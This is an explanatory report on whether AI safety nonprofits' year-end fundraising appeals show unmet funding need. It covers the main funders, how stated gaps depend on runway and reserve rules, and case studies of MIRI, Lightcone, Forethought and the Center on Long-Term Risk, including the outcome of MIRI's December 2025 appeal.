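# Nonprofit fundraising appeals as evidence of unmet demand for AI safety funding

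## What is a fundraising appeal, and who else pays for AI safety work?

A fundraising appeal is a public request for donations, with a stated sum and purpose. Nonprofit organisations working on AI safety (research, policy work and public communication intended to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm) publish appeals every year, mostly in November and December. An organisation's stated gap is the amount it says it still needs, usually for the coming year. Many organisations also describe what they will have to cut if donors do not fill the gap. Two of the best-known organisations that publish appeals are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began as a technical research group and now campaigns against the race to build superintelligent AI, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley,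 California.

The field as a whole has far more money than it had two years ago, and its largest funder expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. When a group says it is short of money, that might still mean good work is going unfunded. To judge whether it does, readers need to know how these organisations normally get their money and how they calculate the shortfall they publish.

### Where the money comes from

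AI safety nonprofits earn little from sales. Lightcone is a partial exception. In an appeal from about 2024, it expected about $1.6 million from renting out Lighthaven, against total costs of about $4.3 million. MIRI (2025) expected no net income even from a 2025 New York Times bestseller by two of its leaders, because producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it brought in. Nearly all other funding has to come from grants and gifts, and a handful of large funders supply most of that.

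Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder by a wide margin. It has mainly advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and Good Ventures has withdrawn from some areas. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion in 2025 across about a dozen causes, including AI, and more than $200 million of that came from other donors. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone, it committed slightly more than in all of 2025. Coefficient usually finds its grants through its own research rather than through applications, according to the *AI Safety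 Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who funds the field.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its method, the S-Process, several evaluators each draw a curve for every applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. Tallinn draws similar curves for how far he wants to defer to each evaluator, and software simulates the resulting grants. The evaluators debate and revise their curves, and Tallinn makes the final adjustments. In 2025, twelve evaluators took part and the recommendations totalled $34.33 million, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The money went to 89 organisations, about 86% of it for AI work.

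An applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does not need broad agreement among evaluators. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, was recommended for $336,000 entirely by one panel of three evaluators, while the other nine evaluators recommended nothing. But SFF's total funding is hard for applicants to predict. The rounds listed in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $42 million for 2023 and $24 million for 2024, and the 2025 round ended far above SFF's forecast of $10–20 million.

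Several smaller funds serve people whom the large ones rarely reach:

- The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave small grants to individuals and new projects. EA Funds, the grantmaking body that housed it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in all, or roughly $42,000 each. Its recent scale was about $3 million a year. The managers decided in 2026 to close it, and EA Funds has started a Transformative AI Fund in its place, with about $1 million of seed money and grants typically below $150,000.
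- The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) pays for projects that apply the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. AI safety is only part of its business. Besceli (2025), in *Marginal funding at EAIF*, reported $1.4 million in 40 grants for 2024 and expected about $2.8 million for 2025.
- Manifund is an open donation platform, where projects post their plans and funding goals in public. It moved about $6 million through 234 grants in 2025. Part of that went through "regrantors", individuals who each receive a budget to give away as they see fit; Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* counts 13 of them, who gave $2 million in 2025.

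The funds depend on donations, so they publish appeals too. In Besceli's post, for example, EAIF asked for $1.9 million because it expected to enter 2026 with $0.9 million and wanted to give $2.8 million again.

Lightcone launched Lightcone Commons in 2026 to run the S-Process for several funders at once. Its first round was expected to pay out $15–25 million, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF*, and further rounds should follow about every three months.

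The Bulletin's estimates for AI safety giving by some of the main funders look like this:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy (advises major donors) | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | $100M |
| SFF | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences (funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt) | $10M | $20M |
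| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M |

These numbers are rough, because some of the 2026 figures are the first half of the year doubled, and money that one funder passes through another can appear twice. The $400 million for Coefficient differs from Coefficient's own figure of $351 million because it comes from public grants in two of its funds. Even so, Coefficient accounts for nearly three quarters of the 2025 column, and an organisation it turns down has few other sources for a similar sum.

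Individual donors are numerous but give small amounts. Longview Philanthropy runs a pooled fund, open to anyone, for catastrophic risks from AI and other new technologies. In 2025 the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, about $690 each. At its 2025 pace, Coefficient committed that much to AI safety in under two days. This comparison excludes donations that individuals make directly to organisations, which are the donations an appeal is meant to raise.

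### What an appeal contains

MIRI's appeal at the end of 2025, its first fundraiser in six years, has nearly all the usual parts. MIRI sought $6 million by midnight on 31 December. Most of the text describes past work: a book, the interviews that followed it, meetings with policymakers, and a draft international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. The appeal then gives a budget, with a middle projection of $8 million for 2026. MIRI wanted two years of spending in reserve, or $16 million, and expected to finish 2025 with $10 million.

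Organisations normally also use an appeal to explain what will happen if they don't raise the money. Some say they will close. MIRI described a much milder consequence, which was that it did not know whether it could add one or two people to its communications team or many more. It also set a stretch target of $10 million to hire faster and run more experiments.

The remaining part is the matching grant, a large funder's promise to add money in proportion to what other donors give, up to a limit. SFF had promised MIRI one dollar for each dollar from anyone else, up to $1.6 million. Other donors therefore had to give $4.4 million for the total to reach $6 million.

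SFF introduced a matching programme in 2025 that makes it harder to treat appeals as a measure of need. Applicants could choose to take some or all of their grant as a matching pledge, and those who did got a boost in the S-Process algorithm. About $9.7 million of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended that year was in matching pledges. An organisation that accepted a pledge then had to find outside donors to unlock it, and a public appeal is the obvious way to find them. The programme therefore probably prompted some of the appeals of late 2025, or at least affected their timing and tone. SFF used matching because it wanted organisations to have more than one source of income and wanted to encourage other donors to give more.

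### Why December

US taxpayers who deduct charitable gifts do so for the calendar year in which they give, so a gift must be made by 31 December to lower that year's tax bill. Many people put off the decision until the last weeks of the year, when charities of all kinds compete for their donations. Fundraisers call this period giving season, and it runs roughly from Giving Tuesday, just after Thanksgiving, to New Year's Eve.

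Another reason is that many AI safety groups budget by the calendar year and tend to know by late autumn which grants they have won. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for instance, planned to announce its main 2026 recommendations in September. An organisation that got less than it hoped for then has a few months to look for other funding.

Most appeals appear on the organisation's own website, LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum, or Manifund, which shows a running total beside the goal. The readers are often people who work in the field or follow it closely. The Effective Altruism Forum also holds themed discussions of giving during the giving season. Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, wrote *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) for one of them, a Funding Strategy Week in November 2026.

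### One organisation, several possible gaps

The Harbour Institute, a hypothetical nonprofit, has ten staff and spends $100,000 a month. It will start the new year with $600,000 in the bank, so its *runway*, the time it can operate on money it already has, is six months.

Keeping the same people and projects for the full year will cost Harbour $1.2 million. This is its *continuation budget*, and Harbour is $600,000 short of it. The board doesn't want to end the year with an empty account, so it also sets a *reserve target* of six months' spending in savings, which adds another $600,000. The director wants $400,000 to hire two researchers and start a summer course. This is an *expansion request*, meaning money for work beyond the present level. The board has agreed to lay off half the staff in the spring unless at least $250,000 comes in. That amount is the *survival threshold*, below which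 an organisation says it will close or make deep cuts.

Harbour's stated gap could honestly be $250,000, $600,000, $1.2 million or $1.6 million, all based on the same bank balance on the same day. If it asks for $1.6 million and raises $700,000, it misses its target by more than half but can still keep everyone employed for the year and save a little. A different institute that asks for $250,000 to stay open and raises $200,000 comes much closer to its target but may have closed by summer.

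### Three ways to read a stated gap

The plainest reading of an appeal is that there is a real shortage, meaning the work is good and the organisation could do it, but nobody has paid for it. Evidence from funders gives this some support. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn had paid for, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund published to connect organisations in need with other donors. Coefficient Giving expects to keep declining many proposals, "even good ones", so that it can prioritise its most important bets. Neither fact shows how much good is being lost, since the next dollar to an organisation may do much less good than the last one did. A shortage may also be temporary. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to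 add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their stock market listings. Anthropic has since listed. If the shortage is real, though, a failed appeal should have visible results in the meantime, such as layoffs or projects that stop.

A stated gap can also be a negotiating position. Lightcone Commons compares nonprofit funding with business. Investors want to get in early because early money buys the most equity, but in nonprofit funding "everyone wants to be last", because a donor who waits may find that someone else has paid. Displacement occurs when one donor's gift causes another to give less to the same organisation, and a large funder who expects it has a reason to hold back. The organisation then has a reason to look short of money and to ask for a lot. It can do so without lying by choosing the largest of several true numbers, as with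 Harbour. This incentive doesn't show that any particular organisation is bluffing. But if the published sum was mainly a bargaining figure, we would expect the organisation to miss it and carry on much as before, or a large donor to step in after the deadline. It therefore matters whether a gap closed at the deadline or only later.

The remaining possibility is a hole in funder coverage, the range of organisations and kinds of work that large funders are able and willing to pay for. The field may have plenty of money while certain groups get none. Grant size is one obstacle. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project runs at all, and that many institutional funders do not make grants that small. Legal and reputational concerns are another. The manager who wrote the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement recalled that grants to individuals, to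 for-profit companies and to work close to policy took disproportionate time and created legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. Even at Coefficient, staff time is the main limit on growth, so an extra billion dollars would not by itself ensure that someone reads a small proposal. Such a hole would show up less in the size of funding gaps than in the same few kinds of organisation reporting them every December, however much the large funders gave that year.

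## What does the sum asked for consist of?

An organisation's stated gap comes out of a short calculation:

gap = planned spending + desired reserve − cash in hand − expected income

Planned spending covers whatever period the organisation picks, usually the coming year. The desired reserve is the money it wants to have left when that period ends. Anyone with access to the accounts can check the cash in hand, but planned spending, the desired reserve and expected income are forecasts or decisions. Changing one of them can add millions to the funding gap or remove it altogether.

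Four appeals from late 2025 show how much depends on those decisions. They came from MIRI, Lightcone and two research groups.

### MIRI's two-year rule

MIRI expected to have $10 million in hand for 2026, which more than covered its $8 million budget for the year. The $6 million gap came entirely from its rule of holding two years' spending, since it wanted another $8 million left at the end of the year and counted on no income.

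If MIRI had aimed for one year's spending instead, it would have had a $2 million surplus. With a target of 18 months' spending, the gap would have been $2 million.

Under the two-year rule, each extra dollar of yearly spending also adds two dollars to the target. At MIRI's 2025 spending of about $7.1 million, the gap would have been $4.2 million. The $8 million budget included roughly $0.6–1 million for new staff, so planned hiring accounts for $1.2–2 million of the $6 million. At the top of MIRI's projections, about $10 million a year, the gap would be $10 million, which is the stretch target.

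MIRI had already applied this rule a year earlier. It dropped a planned fundraiser because it expected to finish 2024 with $16 million, a little over two years' worth of spending at the $6.5–7 million it expected to spend in 2025 (MIRI, 2024). It had spent less than expected in 2024, and its investments in stocks and bonds had done well. So by MIRI's own measure, its need for donations depended partly on investment returns. Its reserves fell by about $6 million over the following year, and in the 2025 appeal MIRI was in effect asking donors to replace that money.

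### Lightcone's three figures

Lightcone, by contrast, had less than a month of runway. It said it needed $1.4 million to survive 2026 and about $2 million to carry on as before, and it hoped to raise $3 million.

The $2 million is the part of Lightcone's spending that income from its Lighthaven venue doesn't cover. In 2025 the venue cost about $3.6 million to run, including $1 million of mortgage interest, and earned about $3.2 million. LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects cost another $1.7 million. Because the gap is the difference between two larger numbers, a modest error in the income forecast changes it a lot. If the venue earned a tenth less than in 2025, Lightcone would need over $300,000 more, about 15% of the gap. This was a real risk because MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that had brought in about $1.2 million of the venue's revenue, was moving to its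 own space. Lightcone still forecast that the venue's revenue would rise slightly.

Donations that took Lightcone from $1.4 million to $2 million would mostly save it from taking out a loan, rather than from closing. If it raised only the lower sum, it planned to borrow against a property it owns next to Lighthaven. It expected to pay about $70,000 a year in interest and to lose another $30,000–50,000 a year in venue income, because the mortgage would restrict how it could use the property. Lightcone also expected the $2 million to cover at least one additional major project and one or two hires, so even its "business as usual" figure included some growth. It wanted to use the third million to try out new people, pay contractors and build up some runway, but it didn't say how much would go to each.

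Lightcone expected to shut down and start selling its venue, Lighthaven, if it raised less than $1.4 million. This is the only survival threshold in the four appeals, and it too depends partly on judgement. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, did not expect to be willing to keep LessWrong going on a much smaller budget. A different leader might have closed Lighthaven and kept LessWrong running.

### Forethought and the Center on Long-Term Risk

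Forethought, a nonprofit that researches how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, asked for $3.9 million to fund an expansion budget. It already had enough money to cover its smaller, baseline budget until mid-December 2026. According to Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), $2.4 million would extend the baseline budget to June 2027. Most of the request would therefore maintain the baseline, and the remaining $1.5 million would pay for expansion.

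Forethought's baseline budget for 2026 was $4.1 million, with about 13 full-time staff, and its expansion budget was $5.1 million, with about 16. It wanted to add three people, at a cost of about $1 million in 2026 and another $0.5 million in the first half of 2027.

The size of Forethought's request depended heavily on its choice of end date. In December 2025 it was asking for enough money to last until June 2027, about 18 months away. If it had calculated only to the end of 2026, the baseline gap would have been about two weeks' spending, or less than $200,000.

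The size of a stated gap also depends on whether it accounts for expected income. Forethought reported on its Manifund page, *Research on how to navigate the transition*, that it had raised $5.2 million in the previous 12 months. It seems to have counted only money it already had when calculating its gap. If it raised as much again in 2026, it could cover the full $3.9 million and have $1.3 million left over. Nobody had promised that money, and private donors can stop giving, so leaving it out was the cautious choice. But this makes the stated gap larger than the amount Forethought was likely to be short in the end.

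The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) works on worst-case risks from advanced AI, including catastrophic conflict between AI systems. It asked for $400,000 to expand in 2026 and to maintain its target of 12 months of reserves. It planned to hire one to three empirical researchers, one conceptual researcher and a community coordinator, and to pay for experiments that need a lot of computing power. It did not say how it would split the money between hiring and reserves. Divided among three to five hires, $400,000 is $80,000–133,000 each, before any spending on computing or reserves, so it probably wouldn't have covered the whole plan for a full year.

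A reserve target also increases the amount an organisation must raise for each hire. If it wants to end each year with 12 months of spending in reserve, it has to raise a new employee's salary twice in the first year, once to pay the employee and once to add to the reserve.

### The money by type

The table below sorts the four requests by purpose, in millions of dollars. It counts Lightcone's request as $2 million and all of MIRI's $6 million as reserves.

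| Organisation | Survival | Continuation above survival | Reserves and runway | Expansion | Expansion and reserves, not split | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Lightcone | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Forethought | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **All four** | **1.4** | **0.6** | **8.4** | **1.5** | **0.4** | **12.3** |

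Only $1.4 million of the $12.3 million, about 11%, was money that an organisation said it needed to survive. About two thirds was for reserves and runway. The split between columns is approximate, since up to $2 million of MIRI's request comes from planned hiring and some of Lightcone's $0.6 million would have gone to new work. Using Lightcone's $3 million figure hardly changes the survival share, but applying a one-year rule to MIRI would cut the total to $6.3 million and double the survival share to 22%, although no organisation would be any closer to closing.

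These four appeals are not a representative sample of the field. MIRI's request makes up almost half of the total, and only Lightcone's includes money needed for survival. The share needed for survival would fall to zero if Lightcone were excluded, and could be much higher if a few small groups about to run out of money were added. The four cases do show that an organisation in no danger of closing can report a large funding gap, so the sum of published gaps would be a very poor measure of how many organisations are in trouble.

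### Do reserves count as need?

If reserves are a luxury, then most of the $12.3 million was not urgent unmet need. MIRI disagrees, arguing that two years of reserves let it hire with confidence, start long projects, and balance fundraising against its other work. In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI wrote that missing its target had left it expecting to spend a lot of 2026 raising money, until later gifts solved the problem. That fundraising would have taken time from the work that donors were paying for.

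The timing of donations is also a reason to hold more than 12 months of spending in reserve. An organisation that raises most of its money in December and starts each year with 12 months of spending will be nearly out of money every December, with no time to respond if that year's appeal fails. If it starts with 18 months of spending, it has another six months to find money or cut back in an orderly way. Lightcone, with less than a month of spending in the bank, has no such buffer.

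The case against large reserves comes from outside AI safety. Joshi's *SoGive rates Open Phil funded charity NTI "too rich"* explains why SoGive, a charity evaluator, marks down organisations with more than 18 months of spending in free reserves. SoGive reasons that if a charity could lose all its income overnight and still maintain its spending for 18 months, donors can probably do more good elsewhere while it uses up its reserves. In SoGive's experience, charities commonly aim for three or six months of reserves, and a year is not an extreme outlier, but anything longer is.

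The charity was the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works on nuclear and biological risks. It held about $85 million and spent about $20 million a year. NTI replied that problems lasting for decades need organisations with a multi-year focus and the finances to support it. Readers of Joshi's post said that a mid-career person with a family may not move house for a job that could disappear within a year, and that major funders sometimes leave a field, as the MacArthur Foundation had done with nuclear risk. They added that charities may hold only a few months' spending because funders push them to, in which case the practice being common doesn't show that it works best.

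Joshi was about 95% confident in the policy on a duty-based view of ethics, but only "over 50%" confident on a view that judges actions by their results, which is the view SoGive normally takes. SoGive also makes a large exception to the policy by ignoring any money that a charity has earmarked for a purpose, even if the plan isn't binding. One reader pointed out that a charity could stop most of its money from counting as reserves by writing down a four-year plan. SoGive replied that this hadn't been a problem so far.

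At its 2026 budget, MIRI had 15 months of spending in reserve when it launched the appeal, which is under the limit. It would have crossed the limit after the first $2 million, and the other $4 million would have taken it to 24 months. Other standards are more generous. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance, an American charity watchdog, allowed free reserves of up to three times yearly spending, according to a copy of its rules in TREE Fund's *Stds for Charitable Accountability* (2015). But that limit is meant to stop charities from hoarding, and a charity well within it may still have no pressing use for another donation.

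Putting a donation in reserve delays its use but doesn't waste it. One comment on Joshi's post gives the example of a charity that spends a quarter of its reserves each year and earns 5% on the rest. Of every dollar given, it spends 25 cents in the first year, about 20 cents in the second, 16 cents in the third and so on, until the whole dollar and the interest are gone. The delay matters if work done now is worth much more than work done later.

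When donations are spent probably matters for AI safety, at least if the organisations are right about the stakes. MIRI described the next few years as a possibly crucial window. Yet if it had raised nothing else and spent $8 million a year, it would not have started spending the new money until about April 2027. A reserve can still change what an organisation does long before it spends the money. If MIRI hires four people in January because the donation means it can pay them for two years, the donation has had its effect in January, but if it would have hired them anyway, the donation has mostly given it peace of mind.

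It seems reasonable, then, to treat about 12 to 18 months of spending as part of the normal cost of running an organisation that depends on donations, and to ask for specific reasons for anything beyond that. It doesn't make sense to compare stated gaps when each organisation has chosen a different rule for its runway. The next table shows roughly what three of the four organisations would have needed, in millions of dollars, if they had all wanted the same runway from the start of 2026. It assumes that each keeps its planned budget, that Lightcone's costs after venue income stay at $2 million a year, and that no other donations arrive. The Center on Long-Term Risk did not give enough figures to include.

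| Runway wanted | MIRI | Lightcone | Forethought, with expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 18 months | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 24 months | 6.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |

MIRI asked for three times as much as Lightcone needed to carry on, but Lightcone had the larger gap under either of the shorter rules. Under the 12-month rule, even with the Center's full $400,000 included, the four organisations together would have needed about $3.6 million instead of $12.3 million. Most of the money they asked for was for spending after 2026.

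### Does growth count?

The argument for counting expansion as need is that an organisation can have good people ready to start and no money to pay them. Forethought was hiring when it made its appeal, and thought it might want to make offers to more people than it could afford. If so, a missing donation would mean that a particular researcher wasn't hired and some research wasn't done. A shortfall in reserves rarely affects the work so directly.

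On the other hand, an organisation can always plan to be larger. A group that fills its expansion budget this year can write a bigger one next year, so its funding gap can persist however much donors give. The extra work may also be less valuable than the group's existing work, since it presumably hired its best candidates and started its best projects first.

Even sympathetic donors may not see an expansion request as urgent. Neel Nanda, a Manifund regrantor, thought Forethought's work was great and had asked it to apply. But in a comment on Forethought's page, he described its funding gap as the cost of 18 months of runway at an aggressive rate of growth. He expected his grant to make Forethought a bit more comfortable with growing quickly, and did not consider it "something critical or deeply counterfactual", meaning that much the same work would probably have happened without it. He gave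 the money anyway, partly because he didn't think donors should always insist on being the last resort.

Donors also have to judge work that doesn't exist yet. When MIRI (2025) posted its appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years, and evidence that its past projects had succeeded. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view, answered that the organisation wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one in detail. The employee accepted that donors who want to buy a known product should give less to MIRI. This is a coherent way to run an organisation, but it makes the size of an expansion request hard to check, because if MIRI plans to try whatever looks promising, it could find a use for $6 million, $10 million or $20 million.

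Expansion requests are therefore better evidence of unmet need when the organisation can name the posts, their cost and the people who might fill them. Forethought came close, since it specified about three extra staff and $1.5 million and was already assessing applicants. The Center on Long-Term Risk named the posts but not what each would cost. MIRI had not decided how many people it would hire.

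## Was MIRI's stated gap closed?

MIRI missed its $6 million target on 31 December 2025 by about $2.6 million. In January 2026 one donor offered more than enough to cover the shortfall, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave another $10 million. The gap therefore closed within about a month after the deadline. MIRI had missed its target in two earlier appeals, and both times enough money arrived within two months.

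### Earlier appeals

Between 2015 and 2019, MIRI ran at least one appeal a year, usually with several targets that would each fund faster growth. The table shows how much MIRI had raised by each deadline, including matching funds. It omits a smaller December 2015 drive, which raised $351,298 according to MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016).

| Appeal | Lowest target | Highest target | Raised by the deadline | Donors |
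|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | $250,000 | $6M | $632,000 | 263 |
| Autumn 2016 | $750,000 | $1.25M | $589,000 | 247 |
| December 2017 | $625,000 | $1.25M | $2.5M | 358 |
| Late 2018 | $500,000 | $1.2M | $952,000 | 348 |
| December 2019 | $1M | $1M | $601,000 | 259 |
| December 2025 | $6M | $10M | $3.4M | about 350 |

Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, described what each of that summer's five fundraising targets would pay for. The lowest would fund one to three more researchers, and $6 million would create a second research team. Ten years later, MIRI needed $6 million just to bring its savings up to two years of spending.

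The 2016 appeal ended on 31 October, about $160,000 short. MIRI guessed in its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) that many donors were waiting until the end of the year. It put up a new counter for the missing $160,000, and by 22 December donors had given that amount without a large funder having to step in.

A year later MIRI raised twice its highest target, helped by a boom in cryptocurrency. Donors gave about two thirds of the money in cryptocurrency, according to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018). The largest gift, $763,970 in Ethereum from the currency's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, arrived near the end of the appeal. The 2018 appeal raised much less, and MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) attributes about 37% of its total to matching schemes.

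MIRI's 2019 fundraiser fell $399,000 short of its goal. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists several possible reasons, including lower cryptocurrency prices and MIRI's policy of keeping most of its research private, which made its research hard for donors to judge. Another possible reason was chance, because MIRI's results depended heavily on one to four large donors each year, many of whom gave only once or occasionally. In 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000.

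MIRI later received much larger sums. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended the main part of a two-year, $7.7 million grant, about 19 times the shortfall. MIRI (2020) expected this and an earlier grant to cover roughly 60% of its budget for two years. In May 2021 an anonymous investor gave cryptocurrency that MIRI sold for $15.6 million, and Buterin gave another $4.4 million, as MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes.

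These three gifts totaled $27.7 million while MIRI was spending $5.4–7.7 million a year, and MIRI stopped running fundraisers. The anonymous investor had limited how much of their gift MIRI could spend each year, and the last $5.6 million became available in 2025. MIRI made its next appeal that December.

### The December 2025 appeal

MIRI had moved from technical research to public communication and governance since its last appeal. MIRI said in its new appeal that it didn't know how many past funders would support that work.

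Donors gave $1,802,437 and unlocked the whole $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), for a total of $3,402,437, or 56.7% of the target. The text of MIRI's recap also gives a total of $3,409,437, but this looks like a typo, since the parts add up to the lower figure.

More than two thirds of the donors' money arrived in the last week. The fundraiser opened on 1 December, and MIRI's figures give the following pattern:

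| Period | From donors | Share | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–24 December | $514,853 | 29% | $21,000 |
| 25–30 December | $705,157 | 39% | $118,000 |
| 31 December | $582,427 | 32% | $582,000 |

People following the campaign had good reason to expect a much worse result. Around 23 December, Mueller (2025) asked on LessWrong, in *Alexander Mueller’s Shortform*, why MIRI was struggling. The fundraiser's page showed $547,024, half of it matching money. One reply projected that donors, who had given $273,000 so far, would reach $368,000 by the deadline if they kept giving at the same rate. Another comment in the thread called the situation "borderline catastrophic" because MIRI stood to lose $1.2 million or more of the matching grant. Donors ultimately gave almost five times the projected sum.

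The projection was too low mainly because it assumed that people give at a steady rate, but the counter was also incomplete. In early January, MIRI (2025) put donations at just over $1.6 million. The figure rose by about $200,000 over the following months as MIRI added cheques posted before the deadline, contributions from donors' employers, and other payments that were slow to arrive.

The tax year ended on 31 December, as did MIRI's chance to unlock the rest of its matching grant. According to MIRI's final figures, about $380,000 of the match was still unclaimed at the start of that day. MIRI believes many donors gave at the end to secure it.

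The 2016 appeal suggests that a deadline can produce a late rush even without a year-end tax incentive. It ended in October, and donations in its final week nearly doubled the total. In 2019, some donors had a reason to hurry at the start of the campaign instead, because Facebook was matching donations on 3 December until its $7 million ran out. That took 14 seconds, and MIRI received a fifth of that year's total within one minute. Donors seem to give when they would lose something by waiting longer. A low running total a week before the deadline is therefore poor evidence that an appeal will fail.

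A low total may even attract donations. One person in the LessWrong thread shared the fundraiser on Twitter because it had raised so little, and donated about $1,000 the same day. Nobody knows how many others reacted this way.

### Who gave in December

MIRI estimates that 155 of the roughly 350 donors had given before. They gave 62% of the money, about $1.1 million, or an average of about $7,200 each. The 195 new donors gave the other 38%, an average of about $3,500 each. Around 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more.

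Returning donors together gave more than MIRI had raised from all donors in 2018 or 2019. Many old supporters were therefore willing to fund the new strategy, or at least still trusted the people running it.

The number of donors is less encouraging. It was about the same as in 2017 and 2018, although MIRI now had a bestselling book and its leaders' interviews had reached millions. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because MIRI counts all anonymous donors as one, but the publicity clearly hadn't brought in thousands of small donors. Attracting donors may not have been its purpose, since MIRI wanted readers to support a halt to the race to superintelligence, which they can do without donating.

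MIRI described the appeal as its largest ever, which is correct if matching money is included, since the previous record was $2.5 million in 2017. The appeal set a record because SFF had offered a much larger match. Without the main matching grants, donors gave about $1.8 million in 2025, compared with about $2.2 million in 2017.

### The gifts of early 2026

A donor who has remained anonymous contacted MIRI in January and offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser's goal. Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. The two gifts total $12.9 million, about seven times what all the December donors gave combined.

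At MIRI's projected budget of $8 million for 2026, each step extended its runway as follows, counting from the start of the year:

| | Money available | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| Before the appeal | $10.0M | 15 months |
| With the money raised in December | $13.4M | 20 months |
| With the anonymous gift | $16.3M | 24 months |
| With Moskovitz's gift | $26.3M | 39 months |

Missing the target was therefore a mild failure. MIRI had enough money for 20 months instead of the 24 it wanted, and nobody's job was in immediate danger. Without the two later gifts, MIRI would probably have hired fewer people.

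The anonymous gift brought MIRI almost exactly to its two-year reserve target. Moskovitz's gift then raised the total received since the start of December to $16.3 million, well past the $10 million stretch target. Two donors had given 79% of that total, SFF 10%, and the other 350 or so donors 11%.

MIRI has long depended on a few large donors. It has had 4,872 contributors in its history, and its *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, lists $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $5.4 million from Buterin. MIRI credited Moskovitz by name this time, but he had also supported it indirectly before. His and Cari Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, paid $6.24 million of the 2020 grant, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020).

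Depending on so few donors is risky because any of them can lose interest. The amount MIRI raised fell from $2.5 million in 2017 to $601,000 in 2019 without a collapse in its number of donors. A gift of $10 million reduces that risk for a while, since MIRI can operate for three years without persuading anyone new. If it gets used to spending at the level the gift allows, it will have to find another gift of that size or many more small ones.

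### Did the appeal bring in the later gifts?

Fairly good evidence suggests that MIRI's published target influenced the size of the $2.9 million gift, and probably the donor's decision to give at all. The donor offered the money to complete the goal, and the amount fits the shortfall as it looked at the time. In January, MIRI had counted a little over $3.2 million including the match, which left it just under $2.8 million short.

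If so, the gift may also have depended on other people not giving. If donors had contributed another $1 million in December, the anonymous donor might have offered only $1.9 million in January, leaving MIRI with the same total. But the donor might also have given the full $2.9 million. MIRI hasn't published enough about the offer to settle this, and people deciding whether to give in December could not have known the offer was coming.

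The evidence that the appeal prompted Moskovitz's gift is much weaker. The gift arrived after the other donor had offered to fill the gap, and it was nearly four times as large as the original shortfall. MIRI thanked him for his generosity but has not said why he gave. The appeal may have drawn his attention to MIRI's plans, or shown him that many other people were willing to fund them. He may equally have been impressed by the book, or have been planning the gift for months.

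The order of events is weak evidence, because MIRI has received large sums after a missed target before, for what seem to be unrelated reasons. Open Philanthropy made a grant in February 2020, two months after the failed 2019 appeal. But it had also made one in February 2019, and a committee set the 2020 amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy would very likely have considered another grant at that point however the appeal had gone. The two very large cryptocurrency gifts of 2021 came when MIRI wasn't running a fundraiser.

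A failed appeal could also have put large donors off. A part-time SFF worker warned in the LessWrong thread that a lack of interest from the public would tend to make SFF less keen to fund MIRI in future, but was unsure by how much. Donors ultimately gave enough to unlock the full match. A large funder looking at MIRI in January would have seen a missed target, but also about 350 supporters and a strong final week.

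A large donor stepped in after the deadline, which is something we would expect if the $6 million was a bargaining figure. During the campaign, someone in the thread guessed that MIRI might have backup funders ready, but called this "pure speculation". MIRI says that the donor approached it, and that before the offer it had expected a year of heavy fundraising. It had also told donors that it already had enough money for 15 months, which an organisation trying to look desperate would be unlikely to do.

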